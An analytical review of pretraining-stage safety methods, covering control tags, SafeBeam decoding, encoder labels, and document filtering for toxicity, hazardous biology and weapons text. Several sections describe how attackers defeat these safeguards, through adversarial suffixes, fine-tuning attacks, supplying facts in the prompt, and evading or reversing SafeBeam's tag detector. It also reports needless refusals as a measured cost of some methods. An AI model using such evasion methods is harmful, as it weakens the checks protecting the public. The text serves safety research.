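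On personal data, conditional training from the start reached a misalignment score of 0.0013. Late training reached 0.0018 when it covered the second half of the tokens and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The paper's text gives "3.3B" tokens for the last-tenth run, which would be the entire training set. This is a misprint, repeated in Korbak's thesis. The setup implies about 300 million tokens, and the figure captions give 330 million. Read as printed, the numbers would suggest that more late training made the model worse, but the worse score came from the shorter run. The paper also describes training from the start as two to three times as effective as the shorter run, but its scores imply a factor of about 1.8.

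The gap was wider under red-teaming. On personal data, attackers needed ten rounds to bring the model trained with tags from the start to the score that a model given tags only late in training reached after one.

This is good evidence that a short correction at the end of training is a poor substitute for feedback throughout, but it does not show that timing alone made the difference, because the models with feedback from the start also got two to ten times as much of it. Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage because adding the two new tags to a trained model's vocabulary worsened both its ability and its behaviour for about the first 100 million tokens, nearly a third of the shorter run.

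However, late training got 10% or 50% of the training budget, a generous share compared with the 0.1% to 1.6% in the fine-tuning studies that Korbak and colleagues cite. The larger omission is reinforcement learning, which was already a standard way to fine-tune assistants. The team tried it but left it out because their results were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that early feedback beats the post-training that developers use.

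### Do the results apply to current models?

The comparison used only models with 124 million parameters, so it cannot show whether the ranking changes with scale. Reflection AI's Beam was pretrained on about 7,000 times as much text as these models. The misalignment scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, which suggests that more data would have helped both methods, but does not show how a larger model would affect them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* finds that filtering medical knowledge becomes more effective as models grow, so the gap between filtering and conditional training may be different in larger models.

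A more basic problem is that Detoxify both labelled the training sentences and scored the finished models' output. If it misses politely worded contempt, such sentences can get a good tag in training, and similar output from the model will also score well in the evaluation. The 92% reduction is therefore a reduction in what Detoxify detects, and people reading the samples might find a smaller one. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* checked unlikelihood independently, using one classifier to label the data and another to score the output, and the reduction in toxicity held up. Korbak and colleagues have no such check for conditional training.

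Their models also had no post-training, whereas most people now use language models as assistants. Instruction tuning might remove or preserve the advantage of a better base model. The OLMo experiment gives some evidence that the advantage survives. After fine-tuning on 150,000 instruction examples, the unlikelihood model still had low toxicity and recognised toxic text well.

The result is least informative about dangerous knowledge. The toxicity and code-style tasks tested behaviour, and the personal-data task counted how often a model wrote anything that looked like personal data, without checking whether it had memorised facts about particular people. A model could succeed on all three tasks by knowing the unwanted material and not writing it, and conditional training is well suited to that. But conditional training also has the model learn from all the text, which is a defect if the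 developer wants a model that does not know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. None of the measures in this comparison would have detected that defect.

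## How well do control tags work in larger models?

Conditional training did best in the 2023 comparison, but only in models with 124 million parameters. That same year, Google used a version of it in PaLM 2, a far larger model, adding toxicity tags to only a fraction of the pretraining data. This suggests that tagging was practical at scale. Rallio (2023) cites PaLM 2 as a precedent in *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, which argues for tagging on behalf of LAION, a group that builds open datasets and models. The best early evidence on how tags compare with filtering in larger models comes from NVIDIA.

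### Toxicity labels at up to 8.3 billion parameters

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split NVIDIA's corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API, a commercial classifier. Only 4.14% scored 0.5 or higher, and the team put a plain-English label such as "This is a toxic post" before nine in ten of those. They also labelled nine in ten of the samples scoring below 0.1 as non-toxic, and left about 65% of all samples unlabelled. For comparison, they trained one model on the corpus without labels and another on a filtered corpus, in which non-toxic samples replaced the toxic 4.14%.

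The table gives the share of *RealToxicityPrompts* openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Filtering | Labels in training only | Labels in training, non-toxic label in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 8.3 billion | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from including the label in the prompt. When the prompt had no label, the models trained on labelled text were slightly more toxic than the filtered ones. With the label, toxicity fell by 60% in the smallest model and by 69.5% in the largest, so there is no sign that labels stop working as models grow, at least in this range. Labelling did not reduce general ability. At 8.3 billion parameters, the labelled model averaged 65.3% on five language benchmarks, against 64.9%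 for ordinary training and 64.8% for filtering.

Labelling only a small part of the data also worked, which makes Google's partial tagging look reasonable. Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled about 7.5% of samples, about half of those toxic. With the non-toxic label in the prompt, the share of openings that led to toxic text was 0.18 at 1.3 billion parameters and 0.25 at 357 million, both well below the shares with ordinary training. Giving the exact toxicity score to two decimal places did much worse than using one fixed label for toxic text and another for clean text.

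Perspective both labelled the data and judged the output, a weakness shared with the 2023 comparison of training objectives, where one classifier also did both. The weakness is somewhat less serious here, because Prabhumoye and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Perspective's scores correlate at 0.97 with human ratings.

### Rewritten text, refusals and a scattered tag

Maini and colleagues worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models and combined tagging with a much bigger change to the training data. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to rewrite the web text that scored 1 to 3 on their 0-to-5 harm scale, keeping the facts but explaining the risks. The rewrites took 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures, and came to more than 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent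 explains the picture to a child.

For text that scored 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. It varied the speakers' names and occupations so that the model would not associate refusals only with the words "User" and "Assistant". It also turned the dialogues into articles about ethics, which it calls moral education data.

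The tag is a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content". The team inserted it at random positions in unsafe segments, amounting to 5% of each segment's length, and never put it in safe text. Korbak and colleagues had placed a tag before each sentence, where it could steer what came next. With tags inside the unsafe segments instead, the model learns to predict the tag in the middle of text that looks harmful, so the tag's predicted probability can serve as a harm detector.

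SafeBeam, the accompanying method for generating text, uses that detector. It modifies beam search, which develops several partial responses, or beams, in parallel. Each step goes as follows:

1. Extend each beam with several of its most probable next tokens, which gives a larger set of candidates.
2. Run the model on each candidate and read off the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
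4. From the remaining half, keep the most probable candidates as the new beams.

Suppose SafeBeam is choosing two beams from four candidates with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and tag probabilities of 4%, 0.2%, 3% and 0.1% respectively. It keeps the second and fourth, which have the lowest tag probabilities, and drops the first and third, even though the first is the most probable continuation. When the response is complete, SafeBeam returns the most probable beam.

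SafeBeam compares candidates with each other, so it discards half of them even if all are harmless and keeps half even if all are harmful. It also needs more computation than plain beam search. With 10 beams and five continuations of each, it evaluates 50 candidates per token, while plain beam search would run the model on 10.

### How much did the tag contribute?

In the main result, attack success fell from 38.8% to 8.4% on harmful requests from four standard safety benchmarks. Both figures are for models that had been pretrained, instruction-tuned on data that included examples of refusals, and then fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

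Maini and colleagues describe all the models as having near-zero attack success after instruction tuning and before the mathematics training. However, they also report that the rate for ordinary pretraining nearly quadrupled during the mathematics training, which implies that it started at about 10%. Safety pretraining mattered mainly because its effect survived this harmless additional training. The effect was also present before instruction tuning. When the team turned harmful requests into unfinished text for the base models to continue, attack success was 44% with ordinary pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining.

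The team added its interventions one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average on nine ability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten harmful text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
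| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.4% | – |

Changes to the data account for 18.8 of the 30.4 points, and the final step accounts for the other 11.6. Moral education adds 5.1 points, the smallest improvement of any step, although Maini and colleagues credit it with the largest gain. It is only the last addition to the best combination without tags. Training only on safe text made the model more compliant with harmful requests, possibly because it had never seen how to handle such material.

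The final step changes both the training data and the decoding, so the 11.6 points cannot be credited to the tag alone. The team also did not test adding tags to raw web text, and tags might help more or less without the rewritten data. With the other interventions in place, inserting tags at 5% of positions gave lower attack success than 3% or 10%.

Another experiment tested whether tags are needed during pretraining by adding them only during instruction tuning, to a model with standard pretraining. After the mathematics training, attacks on this model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen tags from the start. Maini and colleagues conclude that late tagging is brittle. But if "standard pretraining" means raw web text, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the early-tagged model was also trained on rewritten data and refusals that the other model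 never saw. It is fairer to compare each model with its own untagged counterpart. Late tags lowered attack success by roughly a quarter, from 38.8% to about 30%, while early tags and SafeBeam together lowered it by more than half, from 20.0% to 8.4%. Early tagging still does better, but the gap is smaller than in the direct comparison.

Evidence on needless refusals is mixed. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response complied. They report no loss of helpfulness in their results section, but mention a modest loss from needless refusals in their introduction.

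### When should tagging begin?

Maini and colleagues applied every intervention from the first token. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same model size and interventions but varied when the interventions began. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens. Three trained only on safe text until the interventions began, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, and a fourth trained only on safe text throughout. They also repeated the comparison without tags, using only the rewritten text and refusals.

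For ordinary decoding, the team sampled each token from the model's 10 most probable choices. They ran SafeBeam with 10 beams. The best starting point depended on which decoding method they used.

| Test | Lowest attack success, ordinary decoding | Lowest attack success, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Start at 20% or 60% | Start at 0% |
| After instruction tuning | Start at 20% or 60% | Start at 0% |
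| After mathematics fine-tuning | Start at 20% | Start at 0% |
| Optimised adversarial suffixes | No noticeable difference | Start at 20% or 60% |

The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary decoding. This supports the earlier finding that removing harmful text can backfire, although the two studies used the same data and were run by largely the same team.

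SafeBeam may work better with an early start because it depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and starting early gives the model more practice. Sam and colleagues found some support for this when they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell safe web text from unsafe. The probe separated the two best when tagging began at the start of training. Without tags, an early start helped the probe only slightly. This is the clearest evidence in either study that tags change what the model learns, beyond the effect of rewriting and refusals.

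The pattern reverses for adversarial suffixes. The team ran 500 steps of an automatic search for a string of characters that, when added to a harmful request, would make the model begin its reply with "Sure". SafeBeam resisted these strings significantly better when the interventions started at 20% or 60% than when they started at 0% or never. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model integrates safety training more deeply once it has learned basic language, but they have not tested this, and it does not explain why the early start did best in SafeBeam's other tests. The search was not designed to lower the tag's probability, but an attacker who knew about SafeBeam could look for suffixes that both produce the harmful reply and hide it from the detector.

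The models differ in the amount of intervention data as well as the starting time, since interventions cover all 600 billion tokens in the 0% run but only the last 240 billion in the 60% run. Sam and colleagues argue that quantity alone cannot explain the results, because more intervention data did not consistently produce safer models. That is fair, but a combination of timing and quantity could still explain them. The reported spread under ordinary decoding comes from sampling each model five times, and a second pretraining run might rank the starting points differently.

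The benchmark averages were 37.2% for the model with interventions from the start (0%), 36.7% for the 20% start, 35.6% for the 60% start and 36.1% for safe text throughout. Most of the gap between the 0% and safe-only models comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, on which they scored 12.7% and 6.0%. Without it, their averages are within about a quarter of a point of each other. In Maini and colleagues' tests, the safe-only model scored 34.6% on TriviaQA and the raw-data model 35.2%, which suggests that filtering removed few of the facts tested. Sam and colleagues gave their models no worked examples on this test, so practice with questions and answers in the synthetic dialogues may have helped the 0% model as much as extra knowledge did.

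Early interventions slightly improved the models' compliance with harmless requests under ordinary decoding. With SafeBeam, starting early slightly increased refusals, but more of the compliant answers were helpful. Some of these refusals occur because generation stops when the model produces the tag, and a developer can then substitute a standard refusal message.

### Labels outside the text

A tag placed in the prompt has to compete with everything else there. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, describe the problem with a simple formula. If f is the kind of text, such as a Wikipedia article or a Reddit comment, an ordinary model predicts the next token as

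p(token | text so far) = Σ p(token | text so far, f) × p(f | text so far),

where the sum runs over all kinds of text. The last factor is the model's guess about what it is reading, and anyone who writes part of the prompt can shift that guess. Supplying f separately removes the guess from the calculation.

Their model, MANCELLE-3B, has about 3 billion parameters and receives its labels through a separate network called an encoder. The part that writes text can read from the encoder but cannot alter its contents. The model uses 844 labels rather than one good and one bad tag, and each label can be on, off or unspecified for a passage. The team derived the labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often describe. During training, the team also spliced together passages from different documents, so that the preceding text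 was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels.

To test the labels, the team steered replies towards a concept and let an attacker add a suffix to remove it. When the attacker searched for suffixes using a language model, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its original concept score, while two stronger open models steered by instructions in the prompt kept 26% and 19%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning removed only 2 of 37 concepts from MANCELLE-3B, compared with 21 of 47 from a Pythia model of similar size that the team had fine-tuned to follow steering instructions. Part of this advantage may come from learning the labels early, since the Pythia model was trained to follow steering instructions only during fine-tuning.

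Attackers who could write directly into the model's internal activations weakened Castillo and colleagues' steering about as much as they weakened other methods. The main tests also used general concepts, so it is unclear how well the labels would block harmful requests. MANCELLE-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia model, a loss the team attributes to repeating its small dataset nearly ten times. The team estimates that labelling enough text to train in a single pass, without repeating any, would take about half as much compute as pretraining itself.

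*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds short first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, to harmful documents, relating their content to a written set of principles. It also annotates an equal number of harmless documents, so that the model does not associate the commenting voice only with harm. By contrast, a tag used as a detector, like Maini and colleagues', is informative only if it is absent from safe text. The added comments make up 0.55% of a 500-billion-token mix, so they barely lengthen training, but another model has to write them first.

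*MAPLE* (2026) labels text by where it comes from. In tests at up to 3 billion parameters, a single model trained with these labels predicted text from every continent better than one trained without them. This is encouraging for safety tags, which also require one model to keep several kinds of text apart. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model that uses 11 billion parameters at a time, describes labelling each training example with its type, language, domain and source to make learning more efficient. Safety tags are probably too coarse to bring this benefit, since *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only fine-grained labels noticeably speed up pretraining.

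### Tagging harmful text or leaving it out

The main attraction of control tags is that the developer doesn't have to discard any data. *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post inspired by Korbak and colleagues' comparison, points out that one model can then serve several purposes. A developer could allow sexual content for a fiction writer and block it in a customer service bot, or make tagged content less likely without banning it. With filtering, the developer has to make that choice before training starts. How much useful material is lost depends on the filter. In experiments by Prabhumoye and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues, models trained on filtered data scored about the same on general benchmarks as models trained on raw data.

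Supporters also argue that a model needs examples of harmful text to recognise it. NVIDIA's results on this are mixed. At 8.3 billion parameters, the model scored 61.7 at detecting offensive text with labelling and 61.0 with filtering, compared with 54.7 with ordinary training and 50 for guessing. But that filter replaced the toxic samples with clean ones. In a smaller model, dropping toxic documents without replacing them reduced the detection score by 8%.

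The forum post proposes that developers monitor the probability of a bad tag as a "warning light" for harmful output, even when the decoder blocks the tag. This is promising, but a fixed alarm threshold would need care if the tags are scattered through the text, as in Maini and colleagues' method. With tags at 5% of positions, a harmful passage of 100 tokens has only about a 0.6% chance of containing none. A well-calibrated model may therefore assign a low probability to the tag late in a long reply, even a harmful one, because no tags have appeared so far. SafeBeam should suffer less from this because it compares candidates of the same length.

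The most serious objection to control tags is still that the harmful ability stays in the weights, which matters far more for weapons knowledge than for insults. None of the tagging experiments above measured hazardous knowledge, and Sam and colleagues say their method would probably need more work for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Tags may even make the harmful material easier to elicit. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting the toxic label in the prompt makes their model write toxic text. Similarly, Rallio's model becomes a helpful or a very unhelpful chatbot depending on its labels. Rallio presents this as an advantage because readable labels let users and auditors see which values a developer has chosen, but it is an advantage only if the person choosing the labels has good intentions.

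Protection therefore depends on who controls decoding. A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce SafeBeam, even for customers who fine-tune the model through its service. Once the weights are public, anyone can turn SafeBeam off or reverse it so that it selects the candidates with the highest tag probabilities. The other interventions in safety pretraining (rewriting, refusals and moral education) do not need special decoding, and they had already reduced attack success from 38.8% to 20.0% before tags were added. This result is good evidence for changing the training data but offers little support for the tags.

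Labelling errors are harder to assess. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the judges that Maini and colleagues tried and rejected, gave an article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation. Random mistakes like this mostly blur the tag's meaning. Consistent ones, such as toxicity detectors' bias against African American English, are worse, because SafeBeam will then tend to avoid the dialect. Both kinds of error are slow to correct, because changing what a tag means requires relabelling the data and repeating at least part of pretraining. Tagging does at least damage the model's knowledge less than filtering does.

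## What does removing whole documents achieve, and what does it cost?

Document filtering keeps the model from learning anything from flagged text, which control tags are not designed to do. The finished model may still work out some of the missing facts from the remaining text, read them in a prompt, or learn them from an attacker's fine-tuning data. O'Brien and colleagues tested these possibilities for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used models with 6.9 billion parameters and up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning, whereas the closest previous study they cite used models of at most 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps.

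### Filtering biology from 550 billion tokens

The full pipeline applies a word list and then a classifier, which the team fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents. The team skipped the classifier in the main pretraining stage of 500 billion tokens, where both of its filters removed every document that the word list flagged, or 8.42% of the total. The filters differed only in the midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens. There the "strong" filter again used the word list alone and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak" filter added the classifier and removed 4.96%. To keep the share of scientific text about the same, the team replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had not.

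The word list had low precision, so most of the discarded pretraining text was probably harmless biology and medicine. Scoring only the suspect documents took an estimated 0.83% of training compute, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs. If suspect documents are of average length, scoring every document would have taken about 12 times as much compute, or nearly 10% of the training total. The share would be lower for a larger model, because filtering compute depends on the amount of text, while training compute also grows with the number of parameters.

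### What the filtered models knew

The team trained its models only until they could reach 50% on WMDP's biology questions. It then used two stricter versions of the test. The first has 868 multiple-choice questions and leaves out any that three other language models could answer from the options alone. The second, a cloze test of 1,076 questions, never shows the model the options together, so a model that doesn't know the fact can't compare them and eliminate the odd ones. The test measures the model's perplexity on each answer separately, corrects for length, and counts the answer with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice.

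The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test. On multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but better than models trained with circuit-breaking, the post-training method used for comparison.

Filtering had no apparent net effect on abilities outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues measured these with the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the target domain and with tests of common sense and reading. This is a good result, but it is weak evidence about biology itself, where a broad word list is most likely to do damage. The team also concedes that removing so much data may change a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

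The filter was unusually well matched to the test. Its word list came from papers that accompany the WMDP biology questions, so it covered the vocabulary of the topics on which the team then tested its models. A developer filtering for another hazard would first need a comparable collection of papers and, without one, could expect the filter to miss more harmful documents.

### Circuit-breaking and how it compares

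Circuit-breaking starts with a finished model and a set of harmful and harmless texts. The team trained small sets of additional weights at six of the model's layers. The training aimed to keep the model's internal activations unchanged on harmless text and to make them orthogonal to the original activations on harmful text, with no component in the original direction.

If each activation had only two numbers, for example, an original activation of (3, 4) might become (4, −3). The new activation is just as large, but its dot product with the old one is 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so a later layer that detects the old pattern gets no signal from it. The method resembles RMU, the usual unlearning baseline. Some versions in the study added latent adversarial training, in which an adversary alters the activations during training to bring out the unwanted knowledge and the model learns not to output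 it despite those changes.

The table shows which method better suppressed hazardous biology under each attack.

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| 16 solved questions in the prompt | Weaker | Stronger |
| Optimised string in the prompt | Stronger on average | Weaker on average |
| Altered internal activations | Stronger on cloze questions | Stronger on multiple choice, with adversarial training |
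| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles | Unaffected | Soon ineffective |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Stronger | Weaker |
| Passage containing the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Fine-tuning plus such a passage | Fails | Fails |

Filtering and circuit-breaking work about equally well against someone who can only write prompts, but filtering is much more resistant to fine-tuning. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit-breaking, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change. This matters even without an attacker, because companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own data.

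The team ran each attack four times on hazardous biology papers, updating all the weights in two runs and training only a small set of additional weights in the other two. Summarizing the work in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien says the filtered models' performance can improve under this attack but stays well below the unfiltered model's. According to the paper, earlier safeguards failed within several hundred steps or fewer, so filtering resisted the attack more than ten times as long.

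In absolute terms, this is still not much protection. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% as many as pretraining, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They argue that attackers will find it harder to get good data. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they suggest that a fine-tuning collection might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

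This argument is plausible for secret or scattered knowledge, but weaker for published science. Some of the $200,000 paid for test questions, which an attacker does not need, and the attack itself used existing papers. The team also says nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such data relates to the success of an attack.

### When the prompt supplies the missing facts

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. To measure how much this matters, the team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. The models answered the questions once with the abstract in the prompt ("open-book") and once without it ("closed-book").

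The filtered and unfiltered models both did well on the open-book version. This is expected, because the filter removed facts about biology but left plenty of text from which to learn reading comprehension. Models with circuit-breaking often failed even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit-breaking disrupts how a model processes the topic, whether the information comes from its weights or from the prompt.

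Filtering and circuit-breaking therefore cover different weaknesses. Filtering leaves little knowledge for fine-tuning to revive, and circuit-breaking makes it harder for the model to use information that someone else supplies. Models with both defences resisted the prompts containing solved questions and were harder to attack through their activations. They may also have been slightly more resistant to fine-tuning.

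However, no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by an open-book test. This is probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit-breaking, leaving a model that lacks the facts but can use them when the test provides them.

How serious this is depends on the help an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give the model a search tool can also search for the passage directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for questions that a single abstract answers, but less so for combining many papers or adapting a method to new conditions, which this test did not cover.

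This weakness can be useful when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use biology only when a vetted researcher is using it. This would give the researcher much of the knowledge that filtering removed, without giving it to other users.

### Teaching false biology

The team also tried to make models misinformed rather than just ignorant, by mixing false documents into midtraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced these by rewriting the hazardous papers in two ways. The first introduced errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the second changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology.

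The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly during fine-tuning attacks, but there was no compelling evidence that they improved on filtering alone. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous biology test. False text should not teach true facts, so the team suspects that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, some of the score that models regain under any fine-tuning attack may also come from better guessing, and the knowledge may be harder to restore than the scores suggest.

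All these results come from base models without instruction tuning that were weaker than other open models of similar size. The results also concern precise scientific knowledge. When the team fine-tuned models that Maini and colleagues had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content in general, the filtering gave no consistent protection.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried to reduce a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without loss of useful ability. They trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models got the same number of documents without repeating text to replace what the filter removed.

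They had six detection methods to choose from, with very different costs:

- a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written definition of harmful content
- the same judge with a definition that focused on a different aspect of these weapons
- a comparison between an ordinary model and one specialised on harmful text
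- FastText, a very cheap classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words
- a list of names associated with these weapons, which flags documents where the names are frequent

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried it only as a second stage after the small classifier. That combination backfired on real pretraining data. Adding the list of names to the classifier instead did not consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names.

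With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. They subtract the 25 points that guessing would earn from both scores before comparing them:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was about 33% smaller than the unfiltered model's. If we assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, the unfiltered model knew the answers to about 12 questions in 100, and the filtered one knew about 8. The filtered model's raw score was only 9% lower, but this understates the effect because a model that only guesses would still score about 25%.

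The 33% figure is also imprecise, because each accuracy has a reported margin of 0.4 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The model also knew little about weapons to begin with. In a model that scored 85%, the same relative reduction would leave a score of 65%, which is still a lot of hazardous knowledge.

The team tested useful abilities on chemistry and biology, all of MMLU, mathematics, prose and code. For prose and code, it scored each filtered model as 2 minus the ratio of its perplexity to the unfiltered model's. A score of 1 means no change, and a rise in perplexity from 10 to 10.2 gives a score of 0.98.

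Overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt chemistry and biology. The threshold behind the 33% figure caused no significant drop in any of the useful abilities. The mathematics results were noisy, and filtering appeared to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. Since the team tried several thresholds and highlighted one with a good trade-off, a newly trained pair of models might do slightly worse.

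The reduction is modest compared with the chance-level cloze scores in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies had different aims. O'Brien and colleagues removed any pretraining document with two suspect terms, while Chen and colleagues chose a filter that left chemistry and biology intact. The studies also differed in their models, tests and target domains, so we can't tell from them how much more knowledge a stricter version of Anthropic's filter would remove. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

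### How a filter skewed DALL·E 2

Average scores can hide the loss of particular kinds of material. In an early example from 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, which generates images from written descriptions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the filtering changed what the remaining images showed.

OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all the unwanted images, even if that meant many false alarms. It reasoned that it could always teach a model more later, but would struggle to make one forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not violate its content policy.

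To check the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image model, GLIDE, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. The likely cause was that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

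OpenAI used loss weighting to correct the imbalance that filtering caused. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats, leaving one third dogs and two thirds cats. Doubling the training loss on every dog picture restores the balance, as if each one appeared twice.

Real images do not come with such neat labels, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, with equal numbers drawn from each. The weight for an image was

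weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

In the example, dogs make up 50% of the unfiltered data and 33% of the filtered data. A classifier that can only tell cats from dogs would give a dog picture a 60% probability of being from the unfiltered set, so the picture would get a weight of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A cat picture would get a weight of 0.75. Each dog picture would then count twice as much as each cat picture, which restores the original 50/50 balance.

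This classifier has to be imprecise. Every image the filter keeps is also in the unfiltered dataset, so a classifier that learned exactly which images the filter removes would give all the kept images the same weight, and the imbalance would remain. OpenAI therefore used a very simple classifier that could recognise broad categories but could not predict the filter's individual decisions.

The weighting worked well on the words OpenAI had counted, bringing the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within 1% of their original values. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, the model's output on the problematic prompts became much more like that of the unfiltered model. This moved the bias towards men back towards its original level but did not remove it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, written for the next version, still mentions biases that the filtering classifier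 may have learned.

The same problem can arise in text, such as when a biased toxicity filter removes harmless writing in African American English. Weighting could make the surviving examples count for more, but it cannot restore a fact that appeared only in the discarded documents. Very large weights on a few examples would also have the same effect as repeating them many times. O'Brien and colleagues put approved biology documents back into midtraining, which addresses the same imbalance by adding new text. This is better than weighting where enough new text exists.

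Removing data does not always make a model worse. OpenAI deleted near-duplicates from DALL·E 2's training images to stop the model from reproducing them, which removed almost a quarter of the dataset. Human evaluators slightly preferred images from the model trained on the smaller dataset. How much a filter harms a model therefore depends less on the share of data it removes than on whether the remaining data covers similar content.

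### What developers say about their filters

Filtering is now an established practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists it in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) among the common ways to limit a model's capabilities. GovAI's survey *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) counts it as one of five current safeguard practices, alongside post-training, monitoring, access control and evaluations before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the choice of training data as a key way to make open-weight models safer, both in normal use and when someone tampers with them.

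Public detail about how developers filter their data is much harder to find. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content. None had said precisely what it removed, how much, by what method, or how it judged the result. In an Anthropic experiment published the same month, Chen and colleagues gave more detail, naming their methods and reporting scores, but they described the model only as medium-sized and did not report what share of documents the filter removed.

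A proper test of filtering requires training the same model twice, with and without the filter. Without that comparison, a low score on hazardous questions may mean that the filter worked or that the model would have done badly anyway. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, experiments with pretraining data are expensive, slow and prone to error.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

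In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a comparison of this kind for hacking. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the open-weight model Kimi K3, with much more computing power spent on post-training. Moonshot AI promised to release the new model's weights by 4 November. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

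Moonshot found material on cyberattacks and tasks in vulnerability research in its midtraining text and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks for rewards. The News International reports in *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the company removed this material from both stages and kept general programming. Its stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

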